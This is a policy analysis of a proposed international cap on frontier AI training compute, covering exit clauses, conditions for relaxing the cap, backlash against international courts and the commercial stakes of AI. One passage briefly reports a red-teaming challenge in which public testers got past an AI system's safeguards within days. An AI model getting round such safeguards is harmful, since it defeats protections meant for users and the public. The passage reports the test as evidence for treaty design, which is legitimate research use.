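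In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, instead of withdrawing from it. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no suspension clause. Russia alleged American violations, while the United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data. New START expired in February 2026. Under an AI cap, a state that promised to respect the limit but shut out inspectors would give its rivals very little assurance that it was complying, because satellites can count missile silos but not training operations.

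In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. All five exits had taken effect by the end of February 2026. The five countries wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had never joined the convention and was using mines in Ukraine. This is the closest precedent for Finke's worry that parties could abandon a limit because a dangerous neighbour is not bound by it.

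Ukraine had more reason to leave the Ottawa Convention on landmines than any of the states that withdrew, but under the convention a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension. The wartime rule blocked a lawful exit but did not keep Ukraine in compliance, and states might respond the same way to a cap on AI development that barred withdrawal during an AI emergency.

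### American exits from international bodies

The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, after giving a year's notice. It is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, on 31 December 2026, and has left and rejoined it twice before. In January 2026 Trump also announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that few of the 66 are formal organisations of states, and that the United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. It stayed on the Security Council, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. This gives some support to Scher and colleagues' decision to offer Washington a veto on the Executive Council. But the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, even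 though neither could change without its consent. A government can use a veto to block new obligations, but not to remove an existing one that it has come to dislike, such as the cap.

### Should leaving be easy?

An easy exit makes a treaty less risky to join. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because a state that can easily leave a bad agreement is more willing to ratify it and may accept deeper commitments. This could matter a lot for a compute cap, since nobody knows how valuable or dangerous the forbidden models would be. A government that would never accept a permanent strict cap might accept one for a few years.

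An easy right to withdraw also makes each state's commitments less reliable to the others. If China could leave in a month, the United States would be unwise to dismantle data centres or let its research teams disperse. Each side would keep enough in reserve to restart quickly, and each would see the other's reserves as a sign that it planned to leave. Easy exit also helps powerful states extract concessions, as the postal case shows.

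If an agreement is very hard to leave lawfully, a government may cheat instead. Helfer warns that overly strict exit terms can prevent states from reaching an agreement, or lead to widespread violations if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

A long notice period is a possible compromise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that such a clause encourages states to join because it lets them leave if circumstances change and protects them from another state's sudden departure. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties. By Helfer's account, it found exit clauses in 60% of them but in fewer than half of the security agreements. Treaties that had to deal with an incentive to cheat tended to require longer notice. These are patterns in how governments write treaties, so they do not prove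 that longer notice makes a treaty last.

A long delay before withdrawal takes effect can shorten a country's absence from an agreement, as the first US exit from the Paris climate agreement shows. Trump announced the exit in June 2017, but the agreement's waiting and notice periods kept the United States in until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The country rejoined under Biden after 107 days. The twelve-month delay that Scher and colleagues propose would not outlast a presidential term, and a delay of several years might deter the governments that most want the option to leave.

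### Finke's conditions for loosening a cap

Fewer states would want to leave if the parties could raise the cap once it was safe to do so. Finke examines how an agreement might provide for this, assuming that the NATO countries and China have joined, a few weaker AI states have not, and no party can remotely shut down another's chips. Finke calls an event that triggers a higher cap a "relaxation condition". None of the older treaties in the survey set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

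Finke judges each possible condition by whether it tracks the real danger (accuracy), whether the parties can tell that it has been met (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves them (sovereignty), and whether it has worked in earlier treaties (precedent). Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ratings are Finke's own qualitative judgements.

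| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Individual exit for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project run by governments | Medium | High | Low | Low |
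| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for the cap is easy to check, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last year preparing for a huge training run. If the cap were relaxed after a period without incidents, the absence of incidents might only mean that the cap was working, and someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. If the cap were relaxed once states had joined a global project, governments could develop AI together and more cautiously, but this would require unusual cooperation, and any state whose membership was required could block the relaxation by staying out.

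Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy. It is also hard to define in a treaty. A council of experts could decide when the risk was low enough, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. A technical test would be clearer but could still be misleading. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards without any of them succeeding on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its test would have loosened the cap too early.

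Finke therefore recommends starting the cap immediately and settling the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Governments would not have to define safe AI before they understand it, but a state that wanted the cap to end would have an incentive to reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a designated group of parties could approve the next phase if unanimity looked unlikely, though the United States and China would presumably both insist on being in that group.

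### Where the four months come from

Finke would also let a state leave early for extraordinary events with four months' notice, a third of what Scher and colleagues require. Finke bases the figure on a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The parties need to be free to move ahead before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was twelve months, but developers had completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four.

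The calculation implicitly assumes that the parties notice the construction on the first day and give notice at once. A fuller version would be:

longest safe notice = construction time − time to detect it and decide

| Case | Construction time | Time to detect and decide | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's case | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| Same site, slower reaction | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
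| Fastest planned gigawatt site | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| Same site, slower reaction | 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Small cluster in an existing building | 1 month | None | 1 month |

The reaction times and the one-month case are invented, but a small cluster is realistic under a strict cap. Finke assumes the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 260 H100s running at half their rated speed could finish a training run in three months. A non-party that had the chips could put them in an existing building, so the method would give a very short notice period for the strictest caps. There would also be less urgency, because the parties would already own models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

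The method also leaves out algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a rival would need about 30% less compute for the same capability after four months, and only 1/243 as much after five years. If the parties' researchers improved their methods just as quickly, they would keep their lead. But if the treaty restricted their research, as Scher and colleagues propose, a non-party could catch up using the data centres it already had, without any new construction that others might notice.

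Finke's scenario considers only what the departing state needs. The remaining states want a long notice period so they can check what the departing state is doing, try to change its mind, or prepare to leave too. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Finke takes from Koremenos and Nau, so most of them require more notice. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods where states are tempted to cheat, which suggests more than four months for an AI cap.

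Drafters could set two notice periods for withdrawal, perhaps four months if a non-party is about to overtake the parties and twelve months for any other reason. Every government that wanted to leave quickly would claim the shorter period, so the treaty's technical body would have to confirm the threat. It would have to do so within days, possibly using intelligence that the departing state did not want to share.

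## Open defiance of international bodies and the backlash against international courts

A government that dislikes an order from an international body can cheat or leave, but it can also openly refuse to comply while remaining a member, or attack the body itself. The best evidence on these last two responses comes from international courts, which have been giving governments unwelcome orders for decades.

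The United States and China, the two leading AI states, have each openly defied an international ruling against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's waters. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 a tribunal under the Law of the Sea Convention rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea. China declared the ruling void but remains a party to the convention.

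Great powers do sometimes obey international rulings. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate. But governments care much less about steel tariffs than about their security, and they would probably see a cap on frontier AI as a security matter, as in the other two cases.

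### Criticism, pushback, defiance and backlash

*Backlash against International Courts* (Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of resistance. In pushback, critics accept a court's authority but try to reverse the direction of its case law. In backlash, they challenge that authority and want to transform or close the court as well as change the law. Both terms describe what critics attempt, so a failed campaign can still be a backlash.

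Suppose the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft orders Ruritania to halt its company's training run. If a minister only calls the order foolish, that is criticism. If Ruritania's lawyers argue in the next dispute that the body has been counting operations wrongly, that is pushback. If the government lets the run continue, it is openly defying one ruling, though it could still support the rest of the body's work. It moves to backlash if it proposes to abolish the body's power to halt runs, or blocks every appointment of a new head when the post is vacant.

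Pushback is a normal part of any legal system. In *Special Issue* (2018), which draws on five case studies, Madsen and colleagues conclude that pushback is widespread and true backlash is very rare. They think pushback is so frequent partly because many courts give governments no good way to voice disagreement.

### Three African courts

*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) compares three young courts that each faced a serious attack. Each court belonged to a regional economic community and let individuals sue governments, and member states could change its powers only by consensus.

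The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) took its first major case in 2007, from Michael Campbell, a white farmer whose land Zimbabwe intended to seize. In November 2008 the judges ruled that Zimbabwe had denied white farmers access to the courts and discriminated against them by race, and that it owed them compensation. The ruling went against President Robert Mugabe's best-known policy, and he called the case "absolute nonsense". After the judges found Zimbabwe in contempt, his justice minister argued that the tribunal had never legally existed because too few states had ratified its protocol.

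A legal expert hired by the community rejected that argument. Mugabe also withheld Zimbabwe's consent to renew the terms of five judges, which were ending in 2010. Renewal required every state's consent, so the tribunal was left with four judges, too few to accept new cases. By 2013 the last judges' contracts had expired and the tribunal had none left. Other governments then had to choose between no tribunal and the one Zimbabwe would accept, and in 2014 they adopted a protocol that lets only states bring cases.

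The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ruled in 2008 that the Gambia had tortured a journalist, and ordered it to release him and pay $100,000. In 2009, with a second torture case pending, the Gambia proposed six amendments. One would have required victims to go through their national courts first, where they had little hope because the president controlled the judges. Legal experts from across the region advised against the changes, the justice ministers agreed, and the Gambia dropped its proposals.

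Kenya moved much faster. On 27 November 2006 the East African Court of Justice temporarily barred Kenya's nominees from the regional legislature because Kenya had divided the seats among its parties instead of holding an election. Kenya first tried to abolish the court, but Uganda and Tanzania refused. It then tried to remove the court's two Kenyan judges. It did persuade the other two governments to restructure the court, and the three presidents approved the amendments on 14 December.

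| | Southern Africa | West Africa | East Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | To abolish the tribunal and void its rulings | To restrict human-rights cases | To abolish the court and remove two judges |
| What it got | An end to private cases | Nothing | An appeals division, a two-month filing limit and more grounds for removing judges |
| Time from ruling to decision | About 45 months | About 16 months | 17 days |
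| Did it obey the ruling? | Mostly no | No | Yes |

The last row shows why defiance and backlash need separate terms. Kenya weakened the court but held the new election in May 2007, as the judges required. The Gambia failed to weaken the court, and by 2016 it had not complied with either of the torture judgments.

### Why the three outcomes differed

Alter and colleagues think the Gambia's weakness as a small country with few allies contributed to the outcome but did not decide it. The Gambian proposals were the mildest of the three, and other West African governments had lost cases too. Nigeria, the strongest of them, faced many pending suits and had its own reasons to want a weaker court.

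Alter and colleagues give more weight to the officials and campaigners around each court. The ECOWAS secretariat told the judges what the Gambia was proposing and told lawyers' groups about the important meetings in advance. Eleven organisations issued a joint protest, and two sued to stop the amendments. The East African secretariat was required to consult such groups, but the researchers found no evidence that it did so before the amendments passed. The Southern African secretariat at first corrected Zimbabwe's public claims, then grew secretive. Several people told the researchers that its staff had helped Zimbabwe doctor an official communiqué.

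Much of this account rests on interviews, some of them anonymous. The explanations also can't be cleanly separated with only three cases, because the only court to escape unharmed had both the most active defenders and the weakest opponent.

The rules on vacancies deserve more attention in this comparison. ECOWAS judges stay in office until their successors arrive, and the court kept hearing cases when appointments were delayed for several years. The SADC protocol had no rule for what happened when a term ended without agreement on a replacement. A consensus rule lets one friendly government block changes to a court's powers, but it also helps the court's opponents when the court needs consensus to keep its judges.

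### The empty Appellate Body

The United States has used Mugabe's tactic against the World Trade Organization (WTO). For years it has blocked all new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal, and all seven seats are now empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), but the United States refused again.

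WTO panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the ruling never becomes final. "It goes into the void", the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). After a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods in September 2020, the United States appealed to the empty body and kept the tariffs, as 도 recounts in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*. The appeal allowed Washington to do this without defying a final ruling.

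Other members have built a partial substitute, an interim arrangement for appeals that binds only the members that join. The United States has not joined. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reported in March 2026 that 61 members had joined and that the arrangement had resolved two appeals. In November, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties, and the United States objected. Under WTO rules, a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. But if Brazil then won, the United States could again appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases, and leave the dispute unresolved.

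By the end of 2019 the United States, the most powerful member of the World Trade Organization, had disabled part of the organization's enforcement system while remaining a member. This weakens one of Downs and colleagues' better examples, in which deeper trade commitments came with stronger enforcement.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, China, Russia or Israel. It has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects.

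Members of the International Criminal Court have repeatedly failed to arrest suspects who were visiting leaders. South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave in 2015. Mongolia hosted Vladimir Putin in 2024, and Hungary hosted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2025. But in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague. Duterte was no longer president, and his family had fallen out with his successor's. Warrants evidently work much better when the government able to arrest the suspect has little reason to protect him.

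Tajikistan hosted Putin in October 2025, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) criticised it in March 2026 for not arresting him. Tajikistan gave notice of its withdrawal from the court on 20 November. Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) reports seven withdrawals under way, each of which takes a year. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger submitted formal notices in June, having called the court a tool of "neocolonial repression" (Zambian Observer, *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have formally begun the process of withdrawing*, 2026). Chad, Venezuela and Naoero (formerly Nauru) announced their departures after the United States began a campaign in July to dismantle the court.

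Chad's exit from the International Criminal Court shows how hard it is to tell whether a state left because of American pressure or its own objections. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that Chad's foreign minister said an American official had asked the country on 23 July to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its exit four days later. Its formal notice instead cited the court's focus on Africa, a complaint African governments had made long before the American campaign. By Chad's count, nine of the court's 13 investigations and the cases of six of its seven defendants in custody concerned African countries (Walker, 2026, *Five countries announce departure from International Criminal Court*).

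The American campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC) began with sanctions on individuals. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two judges in December 2025, he cited their vote three days earlier against an Israeli appeal (Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* (2025)). On 9 October 2026, the administration sanctioned the court itself. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Rubio said, according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*. The sanctions generally bar American companies and individuals from doing business with the court, but allow some services to continue for 180 days, until April 2027.

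The sanctions can affect more than American firms. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that foreign banks may also drop the court for fear of losing access to the American banking system. Human Rights Watch has an interest in the matter because it is suing to overturn the sanctions programme, but banks have often reacted to American sanctions in this way. According to the Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026), the court had prepared by replacing Microsoft software with open-source programs and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance.

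Eight American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, objected to the sanctions in a joint statement. The European Union could also forbid European companies to comply with them, which the Dutch foreign minister called the "nuclear option", but it had not done so on the day the sanctions were announced (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026).

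### The European Court of Human Rights

European governments have mostly tried to limit the power of the European Court of Human Rights while remaining members. In 2005 the court ruled that Britain could not ban all prisoners from voting. Britain could have complied by letting a few prisoners vote, but in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 against any change. The government did not settle the matter until 2017, when it made minor administrative changes.

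In 2012 Britain used its turn as chair of the Council of Europe to propose curbs on the European Court of Human Rights. The strongest ones didn't get enough support, so the resulting Brighton Declaration was fairly mild. Madsen and colleagues call the declaration pushback. Voeten (2019), in *Populism and Backlashes against International Courts*, counts the British campaign as a backlash because ministers meant to reduce the court's authority and threatened to leave. Both labels are reasonable, since the government did some of each.

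Migration has since replaced prisoners as the main grievance. In May 2025 nine governments, led by Italy and Denmark, complained in an open letter that the court's rulings made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. That December, 27 of the 46 member states signed a similar statement, and all 46 agreed to work on a political declaration about migration and the human-rights convention. Britain's government wanted to stay in the convention and change how courts apply it, while the opposition Conservatives had promised to leave.

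Pushback can change how judges rule without any reform of their court. In 2009 a panel of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy could not require crucifixes in state classrooms. Italy appealed with the backing of several other governments, and in 2011 a larger panel reversed the ruling by 15 votes to 2. Voeten also cites broader evidence that the court has become more restrained in response to criticism. This restraint may have helped the court survive, but it harms people who lose cases because of it.

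Russia went further in 2015, when it passed a law allowing its own courts to decide whether to carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The law followed a judgment that awarded about $2.5 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia remained a member of the Council of Europe until the Council expelled it in 2022 for invading Ukraine.

### Testing the explanations

The expense of a ruling surely affects whether governments attack international courts, as the Yukos award suggests, but it does not fully explain their attacks. Mugabe would hardly have fought a tribunal over a small penalty. But the prisoner-voting judgment cost little to implement, and it caused far more trouble in Britain than earlier judgments about Northern Ireland. Italy has lost more than twice as many cases as Britain at the same court without threatening to leave. Mexico has stayed in the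 system of investment arbitration despite expensive awards against it. A defender of the theory can reply that the political damage from a ruling is what matters, but then needs some way to predict that damage before the government gets angry.

Voeten attributes backlash against international courts to populism, which he defines as the belief that politics should express the will of a pure people against a corrupt elite. Human-rights and investment courts often protect groups that populists have already attacked, such as foreign investors, prisoners or immigrants. Populist leaders can also reject the court itself on the grounds that unelected foreign judges are overruling the people. Voeten identified 28 backlashes since 1990, 18 of which came from populist leaders.

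Populist governments started 64% of the backlashes on Voeten's list. That would make them far more likely than others to start a backlash if populists led 20% of the governments that these courts could rule against, but barely more likely if they led 60%. Voeten acknowledges that the list includes only backlashes, so we can't tell from it which is true.

The Appellate Body is a harder case for the populism theory because three US presidents with very different politics shared the complaint against it. Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016, Trump blocked all new appointments, and Biden continued to block them. The recent ICC withdrawals fit the theory only partly. The military rulers of the Sahel use populist language about colonialism, but Tajikistan's president has held power since the early 1990s and has little need to mobilise voters.

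American officials say that the Appellate Body went beyond what states had agreed to. They list 56 examples between 2000 and 2019 in which they argue it created new rights and obligations. This explanation also fits Southern Africa, where the tribunal heard human-rights claims although the member states had adopted no protocol on them. The ECOWAS Court, which survived, had an explicit human-rights mandate.

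Judicial drift beyond the treaty explains the backlash in East Africa less well. The ruling that enraged Kenya applied a treaty article that required an election, and the judges' boldest human rights ruling, a year later, did not lead to a second restructuring of the court. Drift also doesn't explain the American dispute with the ICC. The court's claim to jurisdiction over anyone who commits a crime on a member's territory, including citizens of non-members, rests on a rule that has been in its founding treaty since 1998.

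Governments also tend to accuse courts of drifting from their mandates when they lose. On one reading, the American complaint is mainly a defence of the import duties that Washington uses to protect its industries. One could test this by checking how often the United States objected to equally inventive rulings in cases it won.

Alter and colleagues' explanation, that courts fall when their allies are weak, works best where the attacker needs others' agreement. In South Africa, for example, judges stopped President Jacob Zuma from withdrawing the country from the ICC without Parliament's approval. But although 132 members support the WTO's Appellate Body, they cannot make a single appointment to it because the United States can keep refusing its consent. Similarly, the ICC's allies cannot lift American sanctions by voting against them.

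### Which powers would provoke a backlash against an AI body

The power to halt a particular company's training run would probably provoke the most resistance, because the order would come from foreign officials and name a national champion. A government that had promised its voters AI leadership might see such an order much as Mugabe saw the Campbell ruling. A fixed cap that the government's own regulator enforces would cause fewer confrontations, because foreign officials would seldom have to single out a company.

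Allowing private complaints would increase the risk of backlash. All three African disputes began with private suits, and all three governments tried to restrict such suits. Yet the lawyers and campaigners who used the courts were also their best defenders. An AI treaty could let whistleblowers send evidence to the technical body in confidence but allow only the body's staff or a member state to open a case. That would spare governments some public defeats, but the body would have fewer supporters who had used it themselves.

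Discretion over the rules is a third source of trouble, and an AI body could not avoid it. In *Populism and International Human Rights Institutions* (2020), Helfer recommends four survival strategies, including caution in interpreting the law. A cautious body would keep to the numerical limit in the treaty. If it tightened its interpretation to keep up with better algorithms, governments would accuse it of drifting from the treaty. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft would partly address that objection.

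The appointment rules may matter more than any of these powers. The effect of vacancies depends on whether developers need permission to train.

| Rule | If the posts are empty | Effect of blocking appointments |
|---|---|---|
| A run needs approval in advance | Nobody can approve a run | Keeps the blocking state's own developers waiting |
| A run is lawful until the body halts it | Nobody can halt a run | Frees every developer from the limit |

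Scher and colleagues use the first rule for medium-sized runs and ban larger ones outright, so a state that blocked appointments would gain nothing unless it also broke the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty is closer to the second rule, so its drafters would need to guard against vacancies. They could copy the ECOWAS provision that keeps officials in office until their successors take over. They should also keep a halt order in force during an appeal. Otherwise, a company could finish its model while its government's appeal waited for judges to be appointed.

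An AI body would also need to survive sanctions. The ICC could replace its office software, but an inspectorate that checked training runs might depend on American chips, cloud services and security tools, which are much harder to replace. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, it could cut off the inspectorate's access to all of these. A body that claimed authority over developers in non-member states would also give the United States the same grievance it has against the ICC.

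### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts can survive a lot of disobedience. The ECOWAS Court kept hearing cases for years while the Gambia ignored it, and its rulings still helped people elsewhere. An AI body has less room for failure, because even one ignored halt order might involve a dangerous model. Defiance alone could therefore damage an AI agreement as much as a successful backlash damages a court.

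The speed of AI training makes this problem worse. Zimbabwe needed almost four years to get its way, but Ruritania's training run takes three months, so a government would only have to stall until the run finished. Helfer's first strategy is to wait for hostile leaders to lose power, and The Gambia did cancel its withdrawal from the ICC after its president lost an election. But an AI body could hardly wait for an election while the run continued.

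Other governments would have more reason to support an AI body than a human-rights court, because a dangerous model could harm them too. Voeten also notes that the populist objection does not necessarily apply to courts that mainly settle disputes between states, since domestic politics cannot always resolve those disputes.

But support from many states may matter little if an agreement depends on two countries. Madsen and colleagues point out that a single departure can end a very small system. The first Central American Court of Justice had five members, and they let it expire in 1918 after a dispute over a ruling against Nicaragua. The vetoes that Scher and colleagues propose would make the United States and China less likely to turn against an AI body. But the body could then enforce its orders mainly against other states, which is close to what Chad says about the ICC.

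Populism might even help an AI body. The courts in Voeten's cases protected people whom populists disliked, whereas a halt order would restrain a rich technology company, and most Americans already think that AI is moving too fast. If a president attacked the body for stopping a billionaire's model, many of his own voters could side with the body. He would do better to object to Chinese inspectors.

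## How limits on commercial technologies differ from other limits

Most arms-control treaties restrain governments, but a compute cap would restrain companies that sell a product. This would create problems that missile treaties mostly avoided. Voters might welcome an international body stopping a billionaire's model, but investors would have paid for that model and customers would be waiting for it. Some companies might also support a cap, since companies have sometimes campaigned for limits on their own products.

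### Owners, users and secrets

The Soviet government carried out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by giving orders to its own army. A government that accepts a compute cap has to pass a law and enforce it on private owners, who can sue, lobby or move. For example, a country's leading AI company could try to rent a data centre in a state that has not joined the treaty.

A handful of companies would lose the most from limits on frontier AI, but the public would lose something too. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, more people would die of curable diseases for each year that limits delayed AI. States did not have to weigh that kind of loss when they agreed to scrap missiles.

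Inspectors would put trade secrets at risk and still struggle to tell what a model is for. A model that helps a bank find and fix flaws in its software could find the same flaws for an intelligence agency that wants to break into the bank's systems.

### What frontier AI is worth to its home economies

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments in 2025. Early in 2026 they told investors to expect more than $600 billion that year, mostly for data centres and chips. The 2026 total would be about 2% of American output.

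The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computers and software and much of the equipment was imported. But a president who read it would still hesitate before signing a cap on AI development. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. Millions of American pensions hold its shares through index funds, so a fall in the share price would hurt even people who know little about AI.

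China has less at stake so far. Its industry ministry put the country's core AI industry at about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, or roughly $170 billion, equal to less than 1% of its economy.

The companies' own forecasts are much larger. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, boasts of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", the revenue it would earn if every potential customer bought from it. That is about the annual output of the United States. At the time, Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters.

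Under a cap, today's models would stay on sale and most data centres would stay in use, so the cost would be whatever bigger models would have added. Nobody has a good estimate of that, and none of these figures measures it. But share prices depend heavily on expected growth, so a government could face a market crash in the week it signed the treaty, years before anyone saw a benefit.

### Two measures of a dual-use technology

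Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but states have still limited many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two measures to try to explain which ones.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on whether the two look alike, how much their development overlaps, whether states deploy them differently, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which is greatest for cheap and versatile technologies.

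When a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to catch cheating. When the technology is also deeply integrated, those inspections reveal more, because an inspector checking one weapon also learns about many other products and forces. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off should therefore be worst when distinguishability is low and integration is high, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

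| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Use in the armed forces | Use in the civilian economy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hardly | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Hardly | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological (since 1953) | Hardly | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
| AI (a forecast) | Hardly | Likely to be wide | Likely to be wide | No effective controls expected |

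Nuclear technology shows that states can accept inspections even when they fear industrial espionage. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. Vaynman and Volpe think that states could accept the inspections because visits to nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that their country was not building a bomb.

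The theory explains the next two rows less well. Chemical and biological technology have the same scores, but only the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe keep chemical technology out of the dead zone because armies use it narrowly, but that is equally true of biological technology. Something other than the two measures must explain why only one treaty has inspections.

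The evidence for the dead zone is also thinner than the full data set suggests. The data set covers 24 technologies and has 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time and count more than once. Only five cases are in the dead zone: biological technology, cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and motor vehicles. States don't seem to have even considered a treaty on motor vehicles.

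A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and Washington could drop the demand. Space technology, by contrast, moved into the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

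Vaynman and Volpe did not score AI, but they predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges", because they expect the signs of military use to be deep in code that no government will want to disclose. Their forecast concerns limits on military AI, whereas a compute cap applies regardless of a model's purpose. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP breaks a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP whether the model is meant for teaching maths or designing weapons.

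A cap on AI training applies whatever a model is for, so inspectors do not have to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. They still have to tell training apart from running models for customers. This is a smaller problem, but the same chips can do both. States also give up more under a cap, because it blocks harmless products such as maths tutors too.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could limit behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by banning AI attacks on hospitals without restricting the models. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That could be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a late response is useless against an irreversible disaster.

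### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They also destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. American producers resisted controls for about a decade, but in 1986 the industry's main American lobby group and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, both supported an international limit.

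The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by 1999. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop.

DuPont had commercial as well as scientific reasons to support a treaty limiting CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements for more. The United States had also banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while European producers kept selling them, and a lawsuit was pushing the Environmental Protection Agency towards further rules. If American companies were going to face limits at home anyway, they were better off with a treaty that also bound their European competitors.

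The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out. Parties stopped buying CFCs from non-parties, and later stopped selling CFCs to them and importing their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their added costs. China and India had both refused to join without financial help. The fund started with up to $240 million and has since approved more than $4 billion. By 2009, every UN member had joined the protocol.

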